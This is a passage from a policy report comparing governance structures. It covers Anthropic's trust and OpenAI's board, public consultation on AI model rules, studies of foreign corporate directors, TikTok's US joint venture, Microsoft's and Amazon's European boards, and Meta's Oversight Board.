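Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His seat was still empty in late October. Stubbs, who joined that month, took a different open seat, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Cuéllar had led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which has scholars in 20 countries, and he now runs Anthropic's relations with governments worldwide. That work could lead Anthropic to give more consideration to foreign governments' views, but he does it as an employee rather than as a trustee. His move also raises a question about independence, since a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its managers.

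Narasimhan is the clearest example of a director with experience at a company based abroad. The trust appointed him in April 2026, and he sits with Liddell on the board's safety and risk committee. Anthropic's announcement cited his more than two decades in medicine and global health. He heads a Swiss drug company, a job that involves dealing with regulators in many countries and disputes over which patients get a scarce product first. That experience is useful to Anthropic, which rations access to its most powerful models. No one in Switzerland chose him, however, and he has no mandate from patients.

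The trust's membership has shifted away from people with experience of work in poor countries. Two of its five founding members, Shah and Kanika Bahl, ran organisations that mostly serve people in low- and middle-income countries, but of the two, only Shah remains. Three of the four newest trustees, including Cuéllar, have advised the US government on security or defence in some capacity. Anthropic expects the fourth, Bernanke, to help with its research on how AI is changing the economy, and Shah praised him for having "guided the country" through the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve's decisions in that crisis also mattered a great deal abroad, so Bernanke has experience running an American institution on which foreigners depend.

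American security experience helps in judging whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model, and a former official may notice an improper government request sooner than a newcomer would. But one of the main arguments for international members was that they would act as a check on the home government, and American security experience is an odd qualification for that role. Christiano's position is odder still, because he serves on OpenAI's upper board while working as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. At the center, he recuses himself from everything that concerns OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which deals with the conflict of interest but does not make him an outsider to Washington.

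Christiano was also one of Anthropic's first five trustees. He left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, and Jason Matheny had left four months earlier to avoid conflicts with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, the research organisation he led, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Christiano has helped oversee the missions of both companies, which suggests that they recruit from a small circle. The trust has apparently been at least one member short since Matheny left, so it could have added someone from another continent at any time without replacing anyone.

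### OpenAI after the 2023 criticism

When Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, its new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. All three were men who had made their careers in the United States. Critics immediately objected to the lack of women, and some added that a company with worldwide effects needed views from other parts of the world.

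The previous board was somewhat more international, at least by origin. Helen Toner, who grew up in Australia, and Ilya Sutskever, who spent most of his childhood in Israel, both voted to dismiss Altman. Their backgrounds seem to have had little to do with the dispute, and an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust.

In March 2024 OpenAI added three women to its board: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who grew up in France and ran the delivery company Instacart. In January 2025 it added Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor in New York who was born in Nigeria. These appointments gave the board experience of global health and of a Japanese company, and two members who grew up outside the United States.

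OpenAI also recruited from the American state. In June 2024 it appointed to its board Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. The agency reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos for offensive operations two years later. Summers resigned in November 2025, and by then Simo had become an OpenAI executive. At the end of 2025 the foundation's board consisted of Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Ogunlesi, Nakasone, Kolter and Altman. Christiano joined in 2026, when Taylor still chaired both boards.

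The critics got part of what they wanted. The board became more varied, and it probably knows more about the world than the three-man board of November 2023 did. But the board chose its new members at its own discretion. No group outside the United States nominated Ogunlesi or can hold him accountable, and OpenAI did not reserve a seat for someone from Africa or Asia.

### Asking the public without giving it seats

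Both companies have also tried consultation. In May 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme offered ten grants of $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners included a project involving Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, and another that combined vTaiwan, a Taiwanese experiment in online lawmaking, with Chatham House, a British research institute.

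The applicants were a more varied group than the people some of the winners consulted. One team asked 500 Americans which values should guide ChatGPT when a user brings it a difficult moral question, such as whether to have an abortion. It then graphed which values participants thought wiser than others. This was a clever way to find agreement between people with opposed politics, but all the participants were in one country. OpenAI itself concluded that reaching participants across the digital divide was difficult and could skew the results. An online exercise can easily leave out people without reliable internet access, even though they too can lose their jobs to AI.

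OpenAI had announced from the start that the experiments would not bind it. Their main direct result was a team that OpenAI set up in January 2024 to build public input into its models. The effect became clearer in August 2025, when the company compared the views of more than 1,000 people in various countries with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It adopted some of the suggested changes and declined others. Participants thus influenced an important document, but their influence was limited because OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to accept.

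Anthropic's exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, went further in one respect, because the company trained a model on the resulting principles. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a constitution, a written set of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to have the public write one. About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, sex, income and region, cast 38,252 votes on proposed principles and added 1,127 statements of their own.

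The researchers turned the statements that had broad support across opinion groups into principles. About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias across nine categories, including age, disability and nationality, and the two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests. Involving the public therefore does not seem to have reduced performance, at least for small models of that period.

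The effect on the product was much smaller. Anthropic kept its own constitution and, when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, added one principle from the public's version, on respect for disability rights. Users in every country got a model slightly influenced by a sample of Americans. That sample could not correct the tilt towards American opinion that Anthropic's researchers had already found in its model, and adopting the whole document might have made the tilt worse.

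A worldwide version is feasible and would cost a company of this size very little. A thousand people in 50 countries would also express a more useful range of views than one trustee from Ghana could. But if the company rejected a rule the participants wanted, none of them would have a seat from which to raise it again at the next meeting.

### Self-appointed guardians

Fried and Reiter have argued against entrusting a company's mission to self-appointed guardians. Their argument readily applies to Anthropic's trust, because its trustees choose their successors and nobody outside the company can remove them if they serve humanity badly. The trustees must also interpret a purpose, "the long-term benefit of humanity", that is vague enough to justify nearly any decision. Shareholders can judge a board by profit, but there is no comparable measure for the trustees, who could go wrong for years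 without anyone being able to prove it.

Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly said that Anthropic as a whole has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, one of those experts, described a Silicon Valley bubble in which people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

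Anthropic can reasonably reply that self-appointment keeps the trustees independent of investors, and that many universities and charities choose their boards the same way. Letting shareholders elect the trustees would be worse for a farmer in Malawi, who owns no shares. The trustees are also subject to some control if founders and employees can overrule them. But founders and employees have a great deal of money in the company, so this check protects the company from the trustees more than it protects the public.

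If the trustees filled their empty seat with an economist from Nairobi, it would help with Kreps's worry, because an outsider to Silicon Valley could question what her colleagues take for granted, and she would vote on four of the company's seven directors. But it would do almost nothing about self-appointment. The other trustees would have chosen her, in consultation with the company, from people they already knew or had heard good things about. She would also need their approval again when her one-year term ended. If she became unpopular by demanding, for example, a published rule on access to new models, they could replace her with someone more agreeable. Filling all five seats with people from five continents wouldn't change this, because the trustees would still answer only to one another.

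The trust could answer the objection to self-appointment by letting an outside body, such as a group of national science academies, fill one or two of its seats for a single term of five or six years. Members who cannot be reappointed have less reason to please anyone. The outside body would also need the power to remove its own nominees, or the trustees would still be choosing themselves indirectly. Under the 2023 rules, the trustees and the board could have agreed to such a change without a shareholder vote.

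Letting academies nominate members would bring back some of the earlier difficulties. Academies in some countries are close to their governments, and Anthropic may not want them involved. When Cuéllar joined the company, he said that "Democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances". Members chosen from abroad might also be unable to see controlled information, and an academy's nominee would have a mandate from scientists rather than the public. OpenAI's foundation could adopt the same arrangement for its own board. The case there is perhaps stronger, because the Safety and Security Committee can stop a release and Anthropic's trustees cannot. Both companies have called for an international body to oversee advanced AI, but neither has given an outside body its own seat.

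## Foreign directors in other multinational companies, including TikTok and Microsoft

Multinational companies have appointed foreign directors for decades, so economists can compare companies that have them with companies that don't. More recently, American law forced TikTok's Chinese owner to accept a separate board for TikTok's American business, and Microsoft offered Europe a separate board for its business there.

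### Good advice and weak oversight

*Globalizing the Boardroom* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2011) examined the boards of American companies in the S&P 1500 index from 1998 to 2006. It counted independent directors as foreign if they lived or worked abroad, regardless of citizenship. Under this rule, OpenAI's Ogunlesi, a Nigerian investor in New York, would be a domestic director, while Anthropic's Narasimhan, who runs a company in Switzerland, would be a foreign one. About 13% of the 9,979 firm-years in the sample (one company in one year) had at least one foreign director, most often from Britain or Canada.

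These directors seem to have helped when their companies bought businesses in their own part of the world. Masulis and colleagues measured how buyers' share prices moved, after adjusting for the market, in the five days around the announcements of 520 foreign acquisitions. Buyers with a director from the target's region did about 2 percentage points better than buyers with no foreign director. A director from some other region made no clear difference. This is plausible, since someone who has spent a career in São Paulo should know which Brazilian companies are worth buying. But the result rests on 47 deals and is significant only at the 10% level, so it could fairly easily be due to chance. Foreign directors also had no measurable effect on joint ventures and alliances abroad, where local knowledge ought to matter too.

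Foreign directors did worse at supervising management. American companies must disclose when a director attends fewer than three quarters of board meetings, and 4.7% of foreign directors fell short in a given year, compared with 1.9% of domestic ones. Companies with a foreign director were about 1 percentage point more likely to deliberately misreport their earnings, against an average risk of about 3%. The gap was wider if the foreign director sat on the audit committee. Companies with a foreign director also paid their chief executives about 10% more and were less likely to dismiss them for poor results.

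Return on assets, which measures profit relative to what a company owns, was about 1 percentage point lower at companies with foreign directors, against an average of 12.7%. Investors seem to have expected weaker performance. Share prices fell by an average of 0.56% around 91 announcements of a foreign appointment and rose by 0.58% around 210 domestic appointments at the same companies. The disadvantage was smaller at companies that made more of their sales in the director's home region. If sales matter more than user numbers, an Indian director might be worth less to OpenAI's shareholders than the number of Indian users suggests, since few ChatGPT users pay.

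This is a problem for anyone who wants foreign directors to restrain an AI company. The foreign directors were good at giving advice, but a company can buy advice from consultants. To restrain a company, directors have to attend meetings, read the accounts and be willing to dismiss the chief executive.

Distance seems to have caused much of the trouble. Canadian directors attended as reliably as domestic ones, but British directors, who share a language and a legal tradition with the United States but have to cross an ocean, did not. Even so, more than 95% of foreign directors met the attendance threshold. Boards can meet by video much more easily now than in 2006, which probably helps attendance but does less for the informal conversations in which directors find out what is going on.

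Masulis and colleagues also excluded companies with two classes of voting shares, because insiders usually control such companies whatever the board does. They would have excluded Anthropic, whose founders hold a special share.

### Whether the foreign directors were the cause

A chief executive who dislikes scrutiny might well choose a director who lives far from headquarters. Weak oversight would then be a cause of the foreign director's appointment rather than a result of it. Masulis and colleagues raised this possibility and tried two ways to account for it.

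One method was to compare each company with itself in years with and without a foreign director, which removes the effect of anything about the company that stays the same. The other method was to use two circumstances that make a foreign appointment more likely but shouldn't otherwise affect profits: a headquarters within 100 kilometres of one of the ten busiest airports for international traffic, and a share listing abroad. Both methods again linked foreign directors to lower returns on assets, although the first showed no clear effect on companies' market value.

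The airport method is reliable only if its assumption holds. A company near JFK also pays New York wages and rents, which may affect its profits. Masulis and colleagues tested whether their two circumstances gave conflicting answers and found that they did not, but two flawed measures can agree. The published version (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2012) was more careful about cause, describing foreign directors as "associated with" misreporting, where the draft had called their companies "more prone" to it.

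D'Lima, Rava and Subasi (2025), in *Navigating global uncertainty*, came closer to a natural experiment by studying events that the companies had not caused. They followed American manufacturers from 2003 to 2019 and looked for sudden jumps in policy uncertainty in their suppliers' countries, such as a surprise election might cause. In an earlier account of the work, Rava, Subasi and D'Lima (2023) reported that a jump was associated with a 1.8% fall in the American buyer's sales and a 2.7% fall in its value. Companies with a board member from the affected country suffered less, especially if they were short of cash or heavily in debt.

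The date of an election in Thailand doesn't depend on who sits on the board of an American furniture maker, so this is better evidence of cause. It still isn't proof, because a company with a Thai director may already have had closer ties to its Thai suppliers. It also doesn't really contradict the older study, because D'Lima and colleagues measured help in a crisis abroad, which is close to the advice that foreign directors had already seemed to be good at giving. They also identified foreign directors by nationality, so some of those directors may have lived in the United States.

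Foreign directors helped the company, but not necessarily their home countries. Yeshiva University's *Foreign Insight, Local Impact*, a summary from the employer of one of the researchers, mentions finding alternative suppliers as one way these directors helped. If an American company replaces a Thai supplier, the change protects the company, but the supplier loses the order.

Evidence from other countries gives an American company less reason to expect foreign directors to improve its performance. *Foreign independent directors and the quality of legal institutions* (Miletkov, Poulsen and Wintoki, 2017) used 62,066 firm-years from 80 countries outside the United States. It found a more positive link between foreign directors and performance where the company's country had weak legal institutions, and where the director came from a country with stronger ones. American courts and securities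 law are strong by world standards, so most foreign directors of an American company would not come from a country with stronger legal institutions.

When companies choose for themselves, they also tend to pick foreign directors from countries similar to their own. *Boards of a Feather* (Barrios, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) covers 169,472 directors of 26,940 companies in 38 countries. The share of foreign directors rose from about 11% in 2000 to 19% in 2013, but on average 63% of them came from a country with the same legal tradition as the company's. When Norway required companies to have more women on their boards, the companies recruited many from abroad, especially from countries similar to Norway. If every AI developer had to have one foreign director, the developers would therefore probably appoint several Britons and Canadians. The rule would have to name a region to bring in directors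 from cities such as Lagos or Jakarta.

Most of this research evaluates boards from the shareholders' point of view. *Foreign ownership and board cultural diversity* (2025), for instance, reports no evidence that culturally diverse boards make a company more valuable. None of these researchers measured whether foreign directors made a product safer or more useful for people in the directors' home countries, so an advocate of representation can accept all of the findings and still support appointing foreign directors.

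### TikTok's American joint venture

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese, so China is the home country and the United States is the host. American officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain users' data or manipulate the algorithm that picks the videos each person sees. They never presented evidence that China had tried to manipulate the algorithm, according to Value the Markets' *Trump signs executive order supporting proposed deal to put TikTok under US*.

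In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control. According to CBS News, the law counts a company based in a "foreign adversary" country as controlling an app if it owns at least 20% of it. The president decides whether a sale satisfies the law. President Trump approved a plan in September 2025, and the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, started on 22 January 2026. Fortune (2025) took the ownership shares from a memo by TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew.

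| Owner | Share of the joint venture |
|---|---|
| Oracle (United States) | 15% |
| Silver Lake (United States) | 15% |
| MGX (United Arab Emirates) | 15% |
| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

ByteDance kept its stake 0.1 percentage points below the legal limit. ByteDance and affiliates of its existing investors together own half of the venture.

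The venture has a board of seven, most of them American. According to NTD's *TikTok US Deal Finalized*, five of the directors are Chew, Egon Durban of Silver Lake, Kenneth Glueck of Oracle, Mark Dooley of the trading firm Susquehanna and Timothy Dattels, an adviser to the investment firm TPG. IANS's *TikTok forms US joint venture under security order* lists the other two as an MGX executive and Raul Fernandez, who runs the technology company DXC and chairs the board's security committee as an independent director. TechInformed reported that under the White House's terms, ByteDance picks one director and has no place on the security committee. Chew, who is Singaporean, presumably fills ByteDance's seat.

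The other six directors can outvote ByteDance's nominee on any ordinary question, but it is less clear whether ByteDance can veto anything. The law firm Thompson Hine noted that the framework agreement was not public when Trump approved it. Such agreements can give even a small owner a veto over matters such as a sale.

On paper, the board has a lot to decide. The venture is responsible for American users' data, the American app and the recommendation algorithm, all hosted in Oracle's cloud, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC established in compliance with the Executive Order*. It also sets safety and content moderation rules for American users. The same data and algorithm requirements apply to ByteDance's other apps, including the video editor CapCut.

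ByteDance kept much of the business that makes money. TikTok's global business still runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States and manages the American app's connection to the rest of TikTok, according to the venture's own announcement, published by Silver Lake. ByteDance also seems to have kept the original algorithm. Value the Markets reported that the American app was to run on a licensed copy, retrained only on American data. The law forbids the new owners to cooperate with ByteDance over the algorithm, and a licence looks much like cooperation, but the law left that judgement to the president, who found the deal acceptable.

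China also had a say. Trump publicly thanked President Xi Jinping for "ultimately, approving the Deal", according to LexisNexis. The United States apparently needed China's cooperation even though it had already passed a ban and had a very large market to offer.

In its *Fact Sheet* (2025), the White House promised a board with national security and cybersecurity credentials, and most of the seats went to investors. American users did not elect the directors, and those who dislike a moderation decision cannot remove a director such as Durban, just as they could not have removed ByteDance's board. The venture also covers only the United States, so its directors have no say in how TikTok treats people in Indonesia or Brazil.

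### Microsoft's and Amazon's European boards

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute between the United States and the European Union, Microsoft announced that a board made up entirely of European nationals and operating under European law would oversee its European data centres. No law required this, but many European governments depend on Microsoft's cloud, and the company wanted to calm their fear that the US government might order it to cut them off.

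The board began work on 26 June 2025. Its members are employees of Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, the subsidiary that owns the company's European data centres, according to an overview that Microsoft published later that year. Neither the announcement nor the overview names the members or mentions any power to refuse an instruction from headquarters. *Digital Sovereignty*, a Microsoft paper for business customers, describes the board's task as keeping cloud operations in line with the laws and expectations of EU member states, which seems closer to compliance than control.

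The parent company in Redmond ultimately owns the Irish subsidiary and can presumably replace the members of the European board. Those members are also employees, so opposing Redmond would mean opposing their employer. The parent's own board grew to 13 members in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

American authorities can also bypass the European board. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, they can demand data that an American provider controls even if it is stored in Dublin. Microsoft emphasises that the Act also protects its right to object when a demand conflicts with European law. But in June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He added that this had never happened.

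Microsoft has promised to go to court against any government order to suspend its European services, but it has not promised to disobey such an order. It said it would write the promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. In case it loses, Microsoft said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them. Public bodies could also move to a fallback service run with Delos, a German cloud company owned by SAP. Microsoft would have little need for these plans if its European board could simply refuse the order.

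The fallback plans and a system called Data Guardian are probably worth more to customers than the board is. Under Data Guardian, Microsoft staff living in Europe must approve and monitor any remote access by the company's engineers to systems that hold European data, so they have a specific power to refuse. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company for its customers, left open whether the commitments as a whole were "more theatre or reality". The board looks more like theatre than the other commitments do, unless Microsoft publishes its powers.

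Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud service for European customers, has a somewhat stronger structure. In June 2025 Amazon said that a new parent company in Germany, managed by EU citizens, would run the service. Its advisory board would have four EU citizens living in the EU, at least one of them with no ties to Amazon, and all would have a legal duty to act in the interest of the European service. Unlike a Microsoft employee, an outsider can object without risking her career. But the board can only advise, and Amazon still owns the German company, so an American order to Amazon would raise much the same problem. Amazon's technical measures offer better protection. It designed the service to keep running if disconnected from the rest of the company's network, and it promised staff in Europe their own copy of the necessary source code.

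### What a host country could get from an AI developer

ByteDance gave up seats because American law required it to, while Microsoft and Amazon created seats to reassure customers. None of the three companies set out to represent its users. A host country seeking influence over an AI developer could copy any of these arrangements, but each would give it something different.

India could pass a law like the American one, requiring OpenAI to run ChatGPT there through a venture with a majority-Indian board. The venture could decide where to store Indians' conversations, which requests the service should refuse and perhaps how to adapt the model to Indian languages. OpenAI would still decide how to train its next model and when to release it in India. Like TikTok's venture, the Indian one would depend on a licence, and a licensed copy of an AI model can be out of date within months. To match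 the American arrangement, OpenAI would also have to give the venture control of a working copy of its model, which is its most valuable secret, and the US government could forbid the export.

OpenAI might prefer to leave India, though the size of its market would make that a hard choice. Compulsion also gives a host government power over what a chatbot tells people, which it could use to suppress criticism of itself.

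A board like Microsoft's would be much easier to get. An AI developer could set one up in a few months at little cost, and the host country would gain some people inside the company whose job is to know that country's laws. Any further benefit would depend on the contracts that accompany the board. If Anthropic had made the same promise as Microsoft before June 2026, it would have had to challenge the American order in court, but Fable 5 would still have become unavailable on the first day unless a judge suspended the order.

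A version of the Swiss deposit would protect a host country better. The developer could leave an encrypted copy of a model with a partner abroad, who would have the right to run it if the service stopped. But the extra copy would add to the risk of theft, and export controls could block the deposit. It would probably work best for older models that the US government no longer worries about. Developers also tend to make such offers to customers with leverage, such as a European ministry that can threaten not to renew its contract, rather than to people without a contract, such as a student in Dhaka who uses a free chatbot.

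Seats for users would need a different model, and the closest one in ordinary company law is employee representation. In German companies with more than 2,000 workers in the country, employees elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. But workers at a German group's foreign subsidiaries generally have no vote, a rule the EU's Court of Justice accepted in a 2017 case about the travel company TUI.

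An AI developer with users in nearly every country would have to let people abroad vote from the start. Somebody would have to decide who counts as a user, stop people from voting with multiple accounts and run the election in dozens of languages. People abroad would then have a director they could dismiss, though the other directors could still outvote her.

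## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took a different approach from TikTok and Microsoft. It kept its directors and set up a separate board, with members from every part of the world, that can overrule the company on whether a particular post stays up.

### Why Facebook created the board

In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, faced several scandals at once. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal details of millions of users without their consent, and Facebook had failed to deal with hate speech during the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Moderation decisions about posts from outside the United States often ignored the local language, culture or politics, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a history the Oversight Board wrote for its fifth anniversary in December 2025. *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent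 Oversight?*, by the board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, puts the share of the company's users outside the United States at 95%.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, floated the idea of a "Supreme Court of Facebook", according to *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, a law review article. Such a court would take some of the blame for unpopular decisions and might make governments less eager to regulate. James Ball wrote in The New World that the company's critics saw the board as a mere nod towards respectability.

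Facebook held workshops and roundtables with more than 650 people in 88 countries, according to its *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020). It named the board's first 20 members in May 2020, and the members chose their first cases that October.

### A slogan from Iran

In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon attacking Ali Khamenei, then Iran's Supreme Leader, with a caption that used the Persian slogan "marg bar" against him. The slogan literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters have long used it to mean "down with". Meta treated it as a threat and removed the post.

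Under the Oversight Board's current bylaws (2025), a user in such a case first appeals to Meta. If that fails, she has 15 days to appeal to the board, where staff sort the appeals and a committee of members picks a few by majority vote. Each standard case then goes to a panel of five members, chosen at random except that at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects. For Iran that is presumably the Middle East and North Africa, which also includes Morocco, so the rule doesn't guarantee a Persian speaker. The panel can ask outside linguists and other experts for help.

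The user can submit a statement, and Meta has to supply the case history and its reasons. All five panellists must vote. The full board then reads the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The board keeps the panellists' names secret, which gives them some protection from a state that might threaten their relatives, though the state could often guess who the regional member was.

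In January 2023 the board overturned the removal. Meta must carry out such a decision within seven days and look for identical posts in a similar context. The board also recommended that Meta stop treating the slogan as a threat when people use it in protests. Meta could have refused, but it agreed to allow the slogan while the protests continued. Instagram posts containing it then rose by 29% across the pages, groups and accounts that the board compared. Events in Iran also affect how often people post the slogan, so the new rule may not explain the whole increase. By December 2025 Meta was working on a broader policy on "calls for death", with comments from the board.

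The binding decision therefore applied to only one post, while the non-binding advice affected everyone else who used the slogan. The board's work on the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly, "martyr") had a similar effect. Meta had removed more posts over this word than over any other, because it assumed that anyone who used the word near the name of a person Meta considered dangerous was praising them. The board explained in 2024 that the word has many other uses, and Meta accepted most of its advice.

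These cases support the argument from knowledge better than the studies of foreign company directors do. But Meta probably employed people who could have explained both words. The board's main contribution may have been that it asked in public and Meta had to answer.

### Who chooses the members and who pays them

Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) explained that the company had accepted, after its consultation, that it should not name the whole board. It chose a few initial members, who then helped it recruit others. Today a committee of members proposes candidates and the full board votes on them. Those who win a majority go to a small group of managers, who make the final decision to appoint or reject them. Meta has no vote on new members, but the managers are also the trustees of the Oversight Board Trust, whom Meta selects.

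Members serve three-year terms, up to a total of nine years, and are renewed automatically if they have done the work in their contracts. The managers can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. These rules protect members much better than one-year terms protect Anthropic's trustees.

Meta funds the board through a trust it set up in Delaware in 2019. Under the trust agreement, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), the trust is irrevocable and Meta gave up all its interests in it. The trust owns a small company that pays the board's members and employs its staff. A 2023 agreement governing that company (Oversight Board, 2023) lists six individual trustees, including Catherine O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court.

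Meta cannot take back its funding over a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to add more. Paul and Wang (2025) report in *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* that Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022, and that its next commitment was at least $35 million a year for three years. A later Reuters report gave that last figure as at least $30 million. Reuters also reported that in May 2026 Meta added only $13 million to keep the board going through 2028.

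Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Its sources attributed this to budget pressures and changing priorities, not to anger at any ruling. But members who want the board to survive now know that it depends on Meta's next decision. A developer could avoid this problem with an endowment of, for example, $750 million, which would provide $30 million a year at a 4% annual payout without further gifts.

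The rules for changing the bylaws protect the board somewhat better. Meta can rewrite the article on its own duties with the managers' consent, but it needs the agreement of two thirds of the board's members to remove a power it has granted there. With 21 members, 14 must agree, so eight can block the change.

### Seven regions without voters

The board must have members from seven regions: the United States and Canada; Latin America and the Caribbean; Europe; Sub-Saharan Africa; the Middle East and North Africa; Central and South Asia; and Asia Pacific and Oceania. If it loses its only member from a region, it has six months to find another.

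At launch, fewer than half of the board's 20 members came from the United States, Canada and Europe, according to Lawfare. The company planned for 40 members, but the board had only 21 in December 2025. In 2020 the company advertised that the members had lived in over 27 countries and spoke at least 29 languages. The Oversight Board's *Working in Partnership* now puts the figures at close to 30 countries and more than 30 languages. Counting the countries where members have lived can overstate the board's diversity, since an American who once worked in Kenya adds Kenya to the total.

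The regional rule requires only one member from each region, so 15 of the 21 members could come from North America. The four co-chairs who wrote about the board in December 2025 were two American law professors, a Mexican lawyer and a former prime minister of Denmark. None came from Africa, Asia or the Middle East. Co-chairs help to set the budget and decide which cases get fast treatment.

People in a region do not choose the Oversight Board members who come from it. Members serve in a personal capacity, and users in India, for example, can neither vote to nominate a member nor remove one.

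### What Meta can keep from the board

Meta can ignore the board's recommendations and can also keep many subjects away from it. WhatsApp, Messenger and private messages on Instagram are outside the board's remit, as are spam and intellectual property disputes. Meta can also withhold information that it considers unnecessary, legally privileged or unsafe to share. The board acknowledges in its own history that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

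Meta also does not have to carry out a decision if doing so could break the law. The board cannot hear a case if the post is illegal in a country connected with it and a decision to allow the post could lead that country's government to act against Meta. Insulting the Supreme Leader is a crime in Iran, but Iran has little power over Meta, which has no office there. A similar post from a country where Meta has employees might never reach a panel. The board can therefore do least for users whose governments are both repressive and able to harm the company.

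### The record, and who counted it

The Oversight Board received 558,235 cases in 2024, all but eight of them from users, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). It issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 cases. Thirty-one of the 65 were summary decisions, in which Meta had already admitted its mistake. Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* lists only 19 summary decisions for the same year, perhaps because the two organisations group cases differently.

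Users in the United States and Canada submitted 33% of the cases and Europeans 25%. Central and South Asia accounted for 7% and Sub-Saharan Africa for 3%. People mostly use an appeals system when they know it exists and expect it to help, so an AI developer that relied on complaints would learn little about its users in places such as Lagos. The selection committee can correct for this by choosing cases for their importance.

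The process is slow. The committee has up to 90 days to select a case, and the panel aims to decide it within 90 days of the board announcing the selection. Together, the two stages can take about six months, roughly the time between the Iranian post and the ruling on it. Expedited cases take at most 30 days. In *Algorithms, appeals, and avenues*, Chala, who mapped 128 of the board's decisions by region and topic, noted that the board still faces scrutiny for being slow and opaque.

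The board's staff track its recommendations and require evidence from Meta before they count one as implemented. Their count in August 2025 was as follows.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented, with published evidence | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| In progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports it as done or as existing practice, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
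| Declined | 46 | 15% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

The annual report combined the first four categories into a headline figure of 74%, slightly less than the 77% they add up to here. Four months later, the board's anniversary history claimed that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations. The evidence supports a figure of about 34%, and more than half of the other recommendations counted in the 75% were still in progress. Both the board and Meta have reason to prefer a high number. Meta's figure at the end of 2024 was 80%, but it included recommendations whose feasibility the company was still assessing.

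Meta followed a third of the board's more than 300 recommendations, which is a lot for advice it was free to ignore. It wrote a crisis protocol after the board asked for one. It also sped up reviews under a programme that had let prominent users' harmful posts stay up for days or longer.

If the board spent about $30 million in 2024, each decision cost roughly $460,000, though the money also paid for the recommendations. That is expensive for a court, but the total was very small for Meta, which took in $30 million in revenue about every hour and a half.

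### The January 2025 overhaul

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely instead on Community Notes, which users write and rate. It also relaxed its rules on contentious subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Many people saw the announcement, made two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, as an adjustment to American politics, but the looser speech rules applied to users everywhere.

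The board had no power to stop any of these changes, including those to the rules it applies. In April it sharply criticised Meta for acting hastily and made 17 recommendations, including that the company assess the effects on human rights. Carozza told Reuters that Meta was still sending the board cases and following up on its recommendations.

Ball described how Meta could exploit this gap by obeying every ruling on an individual post and doing nothing else. Meta has not gone that far. It asked the board how it should extend Community Notes to other countries, which let the board advise before the decision, according to the company's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). In September 2026, as Meta prepared to test the notes in 16 Latin American countries, the board saw benefits for free expression but again warned of risks, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Meta* (2026).

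Elections have also caused friction. In 2023, after a case about a Brazilian general's speech, the board asked Meta for a framework to measure how well it protects elections, and Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had one. In October 2026 the board's co-chairs still issued a public statement, the strongest step open to them without a case to decide, about Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement (Oversight Board, 2026).

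### Yoshino and Lemos's proposal for AI companies

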